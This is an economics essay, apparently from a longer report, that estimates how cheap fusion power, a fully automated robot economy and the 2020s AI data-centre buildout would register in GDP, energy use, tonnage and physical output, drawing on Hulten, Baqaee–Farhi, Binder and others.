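Even very cheap fusion plants would not make all energy cheap. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that reaches final users worldwide. Most of the rest is fuel burned in vehicles, boilers and furnaces. And in the United States, roughly two-fifths of the retail price of electricity pays for the grid that delivers it.

Suppose that fusion cuts the cost of generating American electricity by 90% and nothing else changes. Generation makes up three-fifths of the retail price, so customers pay 54% less. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so they save about 1% of GDP, which is less than the economy usually grows in a year.

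For all energy to become 90% cheaper, drivers and factories would have to switch to electricity or to fuels made with it. Delivering energy would also have to get much cheaper, perhaps because heavy users moved next to the fusion plants. The rest of the scenario assumes all of this happens.

### The first estimate of the gain

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that gives a first estimate of cheap fusion's effect on GDP. If one industry becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the percentage improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem assumes competitive markets with no major distortions. It holds no matter how many other industries depend on the one that improves.

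Although nothing runs without energy, cheaper energy helps a steelworks only by lowering its energy bill. The steelworks can pass the saving on to a carmaker, and the carmaker to its customers, but the total saving can't exceed what everyone was spending on energy before.

Americans spent about 6% of GDP on energy in 2019. Saving 90% of that would be a gain of 5.4%. If the gain arrives evenly over twenty years, it adds 0.26 percentage points a year to growth, raising a 2.5% growth rate to nearly 2.8%. Growth then returns to 2.5%. In a country that spends 10% of GDP on energy, the same saving is a gain of 9%, or 0.43 points a year.

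### When energy is hard or easy to substitute

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, so it can only approximate the effect of a 90% fall in cost. As energy gets cheaper, its share of spending can change, and with it the value of further cost reductions. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes and shows that the correction depends on how energy's share of spending changes.

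If energy and other inputs can't easily replace each other, people buy only a little more energy when its price falls. Energy's share of spending shrinks, and each further price cut matters less. If they can easily replace each other, people find so many uses for cheap energy that its share grows, and each further cut matters more.

A simple model can put numbers on this. Let s be energy's initial share of spending, p its new price as a fraction of the old one, and σ the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else. If the amounts of labour and capital stay the same, output is multiplied by

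[1 − s + s × p^(1−σ)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this formula becomes p^(−s). The table uses s = 0.06 and p = 0.1. Because energy is a small part of spending, σ is also close to the percentage by which people increase their energy use when the price of energy falls by 1%.

| Price responsiveness (σ) | Energy use | Energy's final share of spending | GDP gain | Extra GDP growth per year over 20 years |
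|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | up 6% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low (0.5) | 3.3-fold | 2% | 8.7% | 0.4 points |
| Unit (1) | 10-fold | 6% | 14.8% | 0.7 points |
| High (1.5) | 28-fold | 17% | 27.6% | 1.2 points |

The first row is slightly above Hulten's 5.4% because workers and machines no longer needed to supply energy can make other goods. The gains would also be larger if people invested part of their extra income. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, that investment raises the long-run gain by about half, from 14.8% to roughly 23% in the unit case.

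Stern and Kander estimate that σ was below 1 in Sweden, which supports the upper rows. But their data describe an economy adjusting to gradual changes with the technologies it had. Lighting was closer to the case where σ is 1, since over three centuries people spent a steady share of their income on light as it got cheaper. Nobody has observed how people respond to a 90% fall in the price of all energy, so the rows are better read as possibilities than as a forecast.

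The same model shows why energy feels more important than its 6% share suggests. With low responsiveness, making energy ten times cheaper raises GDP by about 9%, but making it ten times more expensive lowers GDP by about 22%. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for this asymmetry roughly tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Losing most of its energy would badly hurt a rich economy, but gaining much more would help less because it already has enough for its most valuable uses.

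### Energy up tenfold, GDP up 15%

In the unit case, energy use grows by 12% a year for twenty years, doubling every six years. World energy use has never grown that fast for so long. Someone who measured growth by energy would conclude that a revolution had begun, possibly a bigger one than the Industrial Revolution. GDP growth would rise from perhaps 2.5% to 3.2%, and many people would attribute the increase to good economic policy.

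The choice of prices explains much of the gap. In a simplified example, households buy all the energy themselves, starting with $6 worth of energy and $94 worth of other goods. Twenty years later, they have ten times as much energy and the same amount of everything else.

| How the change is valued | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Energy use alone | 900% |
| All goods at old prices | 54% |
| All goods, chain-weighted | 14.8% |
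| All goods at new prices | 5.7% |

Valuing the extra energy at old prices gives $54, which is too much, because people put the first extra kilowatt-hours to uses worth nearly the old price and the last ones to uses worth only a tenth of it. On average, the extra energy is worth about a quarter of the old price to buyers, which is close to what the chain-weighted index records.

The 15% figure therefore describes the change in living standards better than the tenfold figure does. Households would have warmer homes and cheaper flights, but their haircuts, schools and doctors would be much the same. The tenfold figure better describes what the society could physically do, such as move earth, pump water or launch rockets.

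Measuring tonnage would give a third result. If energy accounts for a quarter of the cost of aluminium, the price falls by 22.5%, and with unit-elastic demand, sales rise by 29%. But coal, oil and gas make up around 16 billion of the 107 billion tonnes of material extracted each year, while even a tenfold increase in energy use would need only about 33,000 tonnes of fusion fuel. If fusion replaced fossil fuels, total tonnage would fall unless the extraction of everything else rose by about 18%, so the economy could appear to shrink while energy use grew.

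### What people would do with the extra energy

The value of a tenfold rise in energy use depends on how people use the extra energy. They would waste some of it, use some to make existing goods more cheaply, and use some to do things that were previously impossible or far too expensive. The table shows four uses for 100 terawatt-hours of electricity, based on roughly what today's technology requires.

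| Use of 100 terawatt-hours | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain electric heaters in place of heat pumps | the same warmth that heat pumps give with 33 terawatt-hours |
| Smelting aluminium | about 7 million tonnes, a tenth of world output |
| Desalinating seawater | 50 litres a day for about 1.6 billion people |
| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | about 50 million tonnes |

An energy measure gives all four the same score. The heaters save a household the price of a heat pump, but they use three times as much electricity for the same warmth. A measure of useful work would leave out the extra electricity, since the work needed to keep the house warm has not changed. It still couldn't rank the aluminium against the drinking water.

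Desalination shows how other costs can limit the benefits of cheap energy. Producing a cubic metre of fresh water takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. If electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and the water costs 60 cents in total, energy accounts for about 25 cents. Making electricity 90% cheaper would lower the total to 38 cents, because the membranes, pumps and pipes would cost as much as before. Cities in dry regions would gain a good deal from that, but the water would still be too expensive for growing wheat in a desert. A tonne of wheat needs at least 1,000 cubic metres of water, which would cost $380, well above the usual price of the wheat.

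Carbon removal could use far more energy. Current machines need around 2,000 kilowatt-hours to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide. Removing 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly what people now emit, would take 80,000 terawatt-hours, nearly half the world's present energy supply. The electricity to remove each tonne costs $100 at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and $10 at half a cent. Governments that refuse to pay $100 might pay $10, although they would also have to pay for the machines.

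GDP handles these uses better than an energy total does, because it gives little weight to energy that people value little. But it is weakest for the uses that might matter most. If governments pay $100 a tonne to remove 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, GDP includes $4 trillion of spending, whatever the stable climate is worth. If engineers then halve the cost, the same service adds half as much to nominal GDP. Hulten's theorem has a similar limitation, because it values cheap energy by current spending on energy. A use that nobody can yet afford has no share of that spending, so the model includes it only through a guess about σ.

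### When the change would show

Neither measure would give much early sign of cheap fusion. CFS's 400-megawatt plant would generate about 0.01% of the world's electricity. Araiinejad's cost estimates for a mature plant assume that around 100 gigawatts will be built by 2050. If those plants ran 70% of the time, they would generate electricity equal to about 2% of the world's 2025 use. That would barely show up in energy statistics and not at all in GDP. The construction cost of each new plant would be a much earlier sign.

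Primary energy figures would also depend on how statisticians count fusion. Araiinejad's design turns 1,000 megawatts of heat into 350 megawatts of electricity. If statisticians count the heat, as they do for fission reactors, a country that replaced its solar farms with fusion plants could almost triple the primary energy it recorded for electricity without generating any more electricity. Some companies, including Helion, hope to draw electricity straight from the hot fuel without a steam turbine. Statisticians would need another rule for those plants.

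### Free energy in an automated economy

Energy might matter more in an economy growing as fast as physically possible. Binder's model of an economy in which robots and computers do all the work is one way to test this. With current production techniques, the model's maximum growth rate is about 1.15 per year, compounded continuously, so the economy roughly triples every year and doubles in a little over seven months.

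The energy industries limit growth most in this model, because oil wells and power stations take the longest to produce enough to replace themselves. When Binder sets the cost of all energy to zero, the maximum growth rate rises only to about 1.5, and the doubling time falls to five and a half months. Machine tools and steel then limit growth, because building more factories takes machines and metal however cheap the power is.

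Because growth compounds, a 30% increase in the growth rate would make the economy with free energy about twice as large as the other one after two years. An automated economy that ran on today's solar panels would gain more, because its maximum rate starts at only 0.48. But once energy is no longer the bottleneck, another input limits growth, for much the same reason that GDP gains so little in the human economy when energy is hard to substitute.

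The result also weakens the case for treating energy use as a general measure of industrial growth. When energy is the main constraint, a rise in its supply is good evidence that the rest of the economy can expand. If fusion removed that constraint, machine tool output would be more informative than energy use.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the electricity that runs a computer or a train. Fusion would release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Even if fuel and power plants were free, the resulting heat would limit how much fusion power people could use on Earth.

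Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, object that arguments from physical limits often fail to show how much growth those limits would allow. For waste heat, this is fairly easy to estimate roughly. The world's energy supply of 600 exajoules a year is an average power of 19 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.037 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the sun, so human energy use is still a tiny addition.

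If energy use rose tenfold and none of it came from sunlight, the waste heat would reach 0.37 watts per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 0.3°C. A hundredfold rise would bring it to 3.7 watts. That is about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to cause around 3°C of warming. The time this takes at a yearly growth rate g is

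years = ln(100) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Growth in energy use | Years until it is 100 times today's |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year, the average for 1964–2024 | 222 |
| 12.2% a year, or tenfold in twenty years | 40 |
| 30% a year | 18 |
| Binder's maximum rate with current techniques | 4 |

The economy would therefore take a long time to reach this limit at ordinary growth rates, but not at explosive ones. Energy use could grow a hundredfold first, so the limit would not stop explosive growth from starting. It would stop that growth from continuing for long on Earth, unless the economy came to produce much more with each joule. At 30% growth, energy use would rise another tenfold in only nine more years, and the waste heat would then be 37 watts per square metre, far more than today's climate could absorb without drastic warming.

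Solar power largely avoids the problem because panels mostly use sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway, although a dark panel on pale desert sand absorbs somewhat more than the sand did. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels all add new heat, as would solar power beamed down from space. Moving the heaviest industries off the planet could also allow energy use to grow much further.

Energy use is clearly a better measure than GDP for this question, because the climate responds to how much heat people release, regardless of what they pay for the energy. The measure should include the fusion plants' full heat output, including the two-thirds that never becomes electricity, so the convention that inflates fusion's share of primary energy is the correct one here. The heat limit on energy use does not cap GDP, which can keep growing after energy use levels off, as it has in rich countries.

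## An economy run by robots: growth as the doubling of physical capital

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that once an economy had artificial general intelligence (AGI), it would grow by machines making more machines. AGI here means AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost. Binder models this growth in a fully automated economy and finds that even free energy would raise the growth rate by only about 30%.

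### Why the limit becomes physical

A firm that builds a second factory today has to find workers for it, or the new machines will stand idle. Firms therefore have little reason to build many more machines than the workforce can use. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder expects AGI to remove this limit by controlling robots. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. A factory staffed by robots could help make more robots, and its output could also go into new mines, power plants and factories, which would produce still more. The calculation needs no inventions beyond AGI, because such an economy can grow by copying what it already has.

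Binder does not try to convert this growth into GDP, because machines that make machines would disrupt the prices GDP depends on. Trammell's model of goods that become free shows how GDP could grow steadily while physical capital keeps doubling.

### Two industries, worked by hand

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed techniques can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. This rate is now called the Von Neumann growth rate. An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate it.

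One industry makes steel and the other makes machines. In a year, a machine can either produce 10 tonnes of steel or build one new machine, and each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. Machines wear out at 10% a year. Robots do all the work for free, and nobody consumes anything.

To build one machine a year, the economy needs one machine to do the building and another to supply the steel. Every two machines therefore produce one new machine a year, or 50% of the stock. Since 10% of the stock wears out each year, the economy grows at 40% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every 1.7 years.

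In symbols, let s be the yearly output of steel, m the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate:

s = 10m

m = (g + 0.1) × (0.1s + m)

The first equation sets steel output equal to what the machine builders use. In the second, 0.1s + m is the stock of machines, and the new machines have to cover both growth and replacement. Substituting 10m for s gives m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g is 0.4.

With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning gives

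x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A is the materials an industry uses up, K is the equipment and buildings it needs, and D is the part of that capital it must replace each year.

The invented economy grows 40% a year only if half its machines make steel and half make machines. Suppose it starts with 90 steelmaking machines and 10 machine builders, and no machine can switch jobs. It builds 10 machines a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. If all the new machines are machine builders, after a year it has about 81 steelmakers and 19 machine builders. The total is still 100, but the economy can build nearly twice as many machines a year. Real economies would start out of balance too, since they make many consumer goods and few machine tools.

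### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to American input-output tables from 2017, which cover 398 industries. An entry might be the dollars of steel used to make each dollar's worth of cars. Other official tables list the capital each industry holds, which totals about $34 trillion including public roads, water systems and power plants. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year, and buildings lose 2% to 4%.

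If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, this economy could grow at 61% a year, compounded continuously, doubling every 1.1 years. Running the plants around the clock would raise the rate, because the same machines would produce more.

Labour would still cost money, so Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 in the central estimate. Because it works day and night, it replaces about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year, and the wages saved cover its cost in about six weeks. A server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and replaces the mental work of about 130 workers.

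The second estimate is much less certain because it relies on a figure for the computing power of the human brain, and plausible values for that figure span a factor of 10,000. But even if the robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing, the economy still doubles in a year and a half with plants running around the clock.

The table shows the doubling time in years as Binder adds each constraint to the ones before it.

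| Constraints included | Plants run as now | Around the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two columns, so the final result is roughly one to two years. The maximum rate of 1.15 a year used earlier for cheap fusion comes from a later version of the model, which leaves out capital that only serves human workers.

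The results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour, doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

### Mining, delays and consumption

Mining gets more expensive as companies use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times as large, miners would work ore with 0.15% copper and would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. But costlier metals hardly slow growth, because mining them is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

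Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. The table doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling to account for this and for a switch to renewable power, but that increase looks too small. In a separate calculation for plants running around the clock, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.70 in the table. At those lower rates, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take about a year and a half to double, even without construction delays. The claim that output could double every year therefore depends partly on burning fossil fuels for a while longer.

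Delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished building produce nothing. If the economy grows at rate g and materials wait for time t, a project effectively requires e^(gt) times as much material. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a six-month wait raises the effective requirement by half. The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders use materials gradually, an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

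Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder uses a standard formula for how fast an economy grows if people balance consumption now against consumption later:

growth = (g − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row of the table corresponds to ρ of about 0.1 and η of about 1.5, which cut a rate of 0.59 to about 0.33. Binder suspects that competition would push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year but one consumed half its output, after two years the other would be producing twice as much as the first.

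The fastest growth in this model occurs when people consume nothing. Energy use and machine output could then double every year while nobody lived any better. Real GDP would be just as misleading because it includes investment, and only a measure of consumption would stay flat.

### Adding up physical output in dollars

Binder describes the results as physical output, but the tables are in dollars. This makes no difference in balanced growth, because every industry grows at the same rate.

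This method is exact only if each industry makes a single uniform product at one price. An industry such as electronics makes thousands of products, and their prices affect the figures for its inputs. The errors can be large. The tables imply that Ireland's economy could double in about seven months, but only because multinational companies record profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore leaves Ireland out of its average.

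Prices matter much more during the transition to a robot economy. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now and 17.1% in the fastest-growing version of the economy, while construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5%. Suppose machinery starts at 1% of output and grows 30-fold, while everything else grows by half. At the original prices, machinery's share rises to 17%, but the growth of total output depends on the price used to value machines.

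| Price of machinery | Growth in total output |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the original price | 56% |
| The original price | 79% |
| Twice the original price | 106% |

Binder expects physical goods to get more expensive at first, as investors compete for scarce machine tools and building workers. Human factory employment might even rise. Later, mass production would make the same goods much cheaper. An analyst would have to decide which of these prices to use, just as economists did with Soviet tractors.

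Tracking a single physical series, such as electricity generation, avoids this choice. In a version of the model with 71 industries, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Electricity growth during the first doubling is about 19% a year, several times the recent rate, so the change would be easy to see. Total output also takes several years to double the first time, even if AGI already exists at the start.

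### Solar panels that repay their energy in days

The calculations so far assume existing technology, apart from AGI. Binder has also estimated how fast an energy system could copy itself if engineers designed it for that purpose.

The key quantity is energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, so it can double about once a week at most.

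The silicon panels in today's solar power stations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of their material helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's design needs to last only one year, because most panels are new in an economy that doubles every few months. A film a few hundred nanometres thick absorbs the light, and other thin films keep out moisture. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system generates the energy used to build it in 10.4 days.

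The factories that make the panels take energy to build as well. In a slow-growing economy, this adds little to each panel, since a factory makes panels for decades. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and have made few panels so far. Binder's equation for the growth rate g is in effect

1 = gT + g²B

T is the payback time without counting factories, and B reflects the energy used to build the factories. If T is 10.4 days and B is 154 days squared, the growth rate g is 0.054 a day, so the doubling time is 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise it to 16 days. Across several versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if each step in the supply chain adds as much as 12 days of transport.

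This is a limit for energy alone, and it assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress. The light-absorbing film would be made partly of perovskites, crystals that nobody yet uses in this kind of panel on a large scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy supply, after which the design would need other materials or sources. Binder suspects that robots and computer chips would take longer to reproduce than power systems because their supply chains are longer and more complex. The estimate suggests that energy is less likely to be the slowest part of an advanced robot economy, but it doesn't show that the whole economy could double in weeks.

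### Faster growth in stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, using cameras and sensors to advise each one, and reorganises whole factories. They conclude that physical output could rise about tenfold, after multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving to manual work.

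That seems high if machines limit output, as they do in Binder's model. Running every American plant every hour of the year would only roughly double what existing machines produce. A tenfold rise would need many more machines, or much better ways of using them.

In their second stage, robots replace human workers and make more robots. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI would run the factories better and for longer hours. Their approach resembles Binder's but is much cruder, since it treats all manufacturing as one industry.

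They also expect robots to get cheaper with experience. Across the American economy, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of output. If robots follow that pattern and their first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only six years in total, so some physical limit must stop the pattern from continuing.

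The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Forethought guesses how fast such machines could multiply by looking at how fast animals do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy has to start from rock and sunlight.

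The researcher Carl Shulman also thinks growth would depend on how fast the machine economy could copy itself, and that a doubling every few months may be conservative. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he uses energy to estimate how large such an economy could become. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that would supply about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, each person's share could power 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

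Shulman says the large increase in computing power hasn't already made economic growth explode because computers could do only a small share of all tasks, so a shortage of other inputs soon limited the benefit of more computing. Historically, each doubling of computing increased the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to approach a full doubling as AI learns to do more of people's work. The change in revenue per doubling of computing is therefore a useful early sign of explosive growth that neither energy use nor tonnage can provide.

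### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate world production by type.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

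A simple count would put output at almost 50 million robots a year. About two-thirds of them are wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are growing fastest, but people buy them mainly for research and marketing because most can't yet do much useful work. The count could therefore rise because households are buying more robot vacuums or companies are buying more robots for publicity. Counting the hours of human work that robots replace would be much more informative, but harder.

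Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them jumped, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, small gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If all the reducers the world now makes went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Makers could expand production, since reducers are much easier to make than chips.

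If each robot replaced four workers, 10 million robots a year would replace 40 million workers, a small share of the billions who do physical work. Denain and Rivière assume that people still manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures cover the years before Binder's growth rates could apply.

### Bottlenecks, regulation and demand

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it too, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that anyone can learn the remaining task. If it needs rare skills, production could stall much sooner. Input-output tables don't record such skills, only what a factory buys, such as steel and electricity.

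People disagree about whether robots could ever do everything. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could keep itself running and growing if all humans died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Some economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the real disagreement with them is over whether full automation will happen. Binder thinks their forecasts implicitly assume it won't, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

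Governments could also refuse to allow the construction. Local rules in much of the rich world already stop people from building profitable homes and power plants. Shulman points out that China and Dubai have built cities very quickly, and that the gains from allowing construction would be much larger in a robot economy. Binder adds that if one country forbade the robots, another could build them and overtake it. Neither argument rules out a long delay, especially if the few countries that make advanced chips agreed to limit their sale.

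A third doubt is whether anyone would want so much output. Machines that only make machines are a poor investment unless someone eventually buys the products. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is between three and four doublings, so demand for ordinary goods could support several years of very fast growth. The thousandfold growth that some forecasters discuss would require other sources of demand, such as computing, weapons or space projects.

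These doubts all remain because the model calculates only how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners chose to expand it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Binder's interview with Forethought argues that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

### Why physical output matters for military power

American war planners helped fund input-output tables because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder thinks physical output is the right measure for much the same reason. An artillery shell does the same damage whether it costs $500 or $5,000, but a fall in its price lowers its weight in GDP. GDP also includes services such as haircuts and legal advice, which add little to military strength.

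Full automation would strengthen the argument, because a country could produce and operate weapons with very few people. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much. Its lead in GDP might be much smaller, depending on how far the prices of its weapons and machines had fallen.

The Soviet example supports part of this argument, since heavy industry helped make the country a military superpower even though its people were much poorer than Americans. But tonnes of steel were only a rough guide to its strength, because the quality of weapons matters as well as their number, and a country with enough nuclear weapons can deter a rival with many more factories. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether having twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year lead in technology. If so, research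 capacity may matter more than the volume of goods.

For a military planner, the output of drones, shells and machine tools would be a more useful measure than GDP or total tonnage. Machine tool output is especially informative because it indicates how quickly a country could make more of everything else.

### When energy use might be a thousand times higher

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka asked Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. This measure doesn't depend on prices, and no ordinary boom could reach the threshold. At the growth rate of the past 60 years, reaching it would take more than three centuries.

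Kokotajlo's median for the energy threshold was 2031, and *AI Timelines* gives Erdil's as 2177. They also disagreed about when AI could do 99% of jobs that people do remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil was 36 years for remote jobs and 146 years for the energy threshold. Erdil distrusts arguments for wild conclusions because people can tell a convincing story either way, so he was particularly doubtful of the energy forecast. He later wrote that AI had moved faster than he expected and shortened his estimate for remote jobs to 30 years.

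A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. At one doubling every 1.2 years, that takes 12 years, even if the economy starts out fully automated with every industry already the right size. Kokotajlo's date therefore requires much better technology than Binder's main model assumes. With a doubling every 16 days, the same rise would take less than six months.

The threshold of a thousand times today's 19 terawatts is 19,000 terawatts, about 11% of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Binder estimates that panels covering all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts, or about 300 times today's energy use. The rest would have to come from panels at sea or in space, or from a source such as fusion, whose waste heat would be a serious problem at that scale.

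The threshold is also close to a level on the Kardashev scale. Kardashev's own Type I civilisation used about as much energy as humanity did in 1964. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the scale into a formula:

K = (log₁₀P − 6) ÷ 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity now scores about 0.73, and a thousandfold rise would bring it to 1.03, just past Sagan's Type I. Reaching Type II, the full output of the sun, would take about 44 doublings from today's level. That is roughly the energy Shulman means when he says the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much as the Earth. The scale is good for comparing what civilisations could physically do, but a wasteful civilisation scores higher than one that gets the same results with less energy.

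Other forecasters expect much slower growth. The 28 people who answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) predicted about 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, between two and three times what the world uses now. That would still be faster growth than the world has ever sustained.

Even Kokotajlo expected energy use to soar only after the decisive advances in AI, too late to be much use as a warning. In January 2025, another forum user assumed steady growth up to 2031 and calculated that energy use would have to reach about 32 times its 2023 level by 2027. Kokotajlo replied that he expected nothing unusual by then. He thought AGI would arrive around 2027, far more capable AI within a year of that, and a robot economy that could copy itself within about three more years.

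## The AI expansion of the 2020s in GDP, electricity and computation

AI companies and their suppliers are building data centres fast enough to affect the American national accounts. Nobody yet knows how important this expansion will be, but measuring it by GDP, electricity or computation already gives very different results for the same few years.

### GDP and productivity

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Over the four quarters to September 2026, it averaged about 2.2%, which is ordinary for the United States.

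Productivity growth is also within its historical range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows output per hour in non-farm businesses rising 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In the Federal Reserve paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They think AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, since most firms use it lightly or not at all.

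### How much of the growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports three of them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

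These estimates differ in the periods and kinds of spending they cover, and in how they treat imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. BEA subtracts imports because GDP measures domestic production, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. An economist who looks only at investment will still credit AI with $1 million of growth.

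Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that technology investment, before subtracting imports, accounted for half of the growth in American GDP over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers.

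Three Federal Reserve economists used a broader definition of AI spending that includes construction and power equipment. They estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). That contribution is net of imports, and net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. A single revision to GDP can be larger than either figure. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised the estimate by 0.9 points a month later.

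All these estimates measure the building of AI rather than its use. GDP would have risen just as much if companies had built the same data centres and found no customers for them.

### Electricity, spending and computing power

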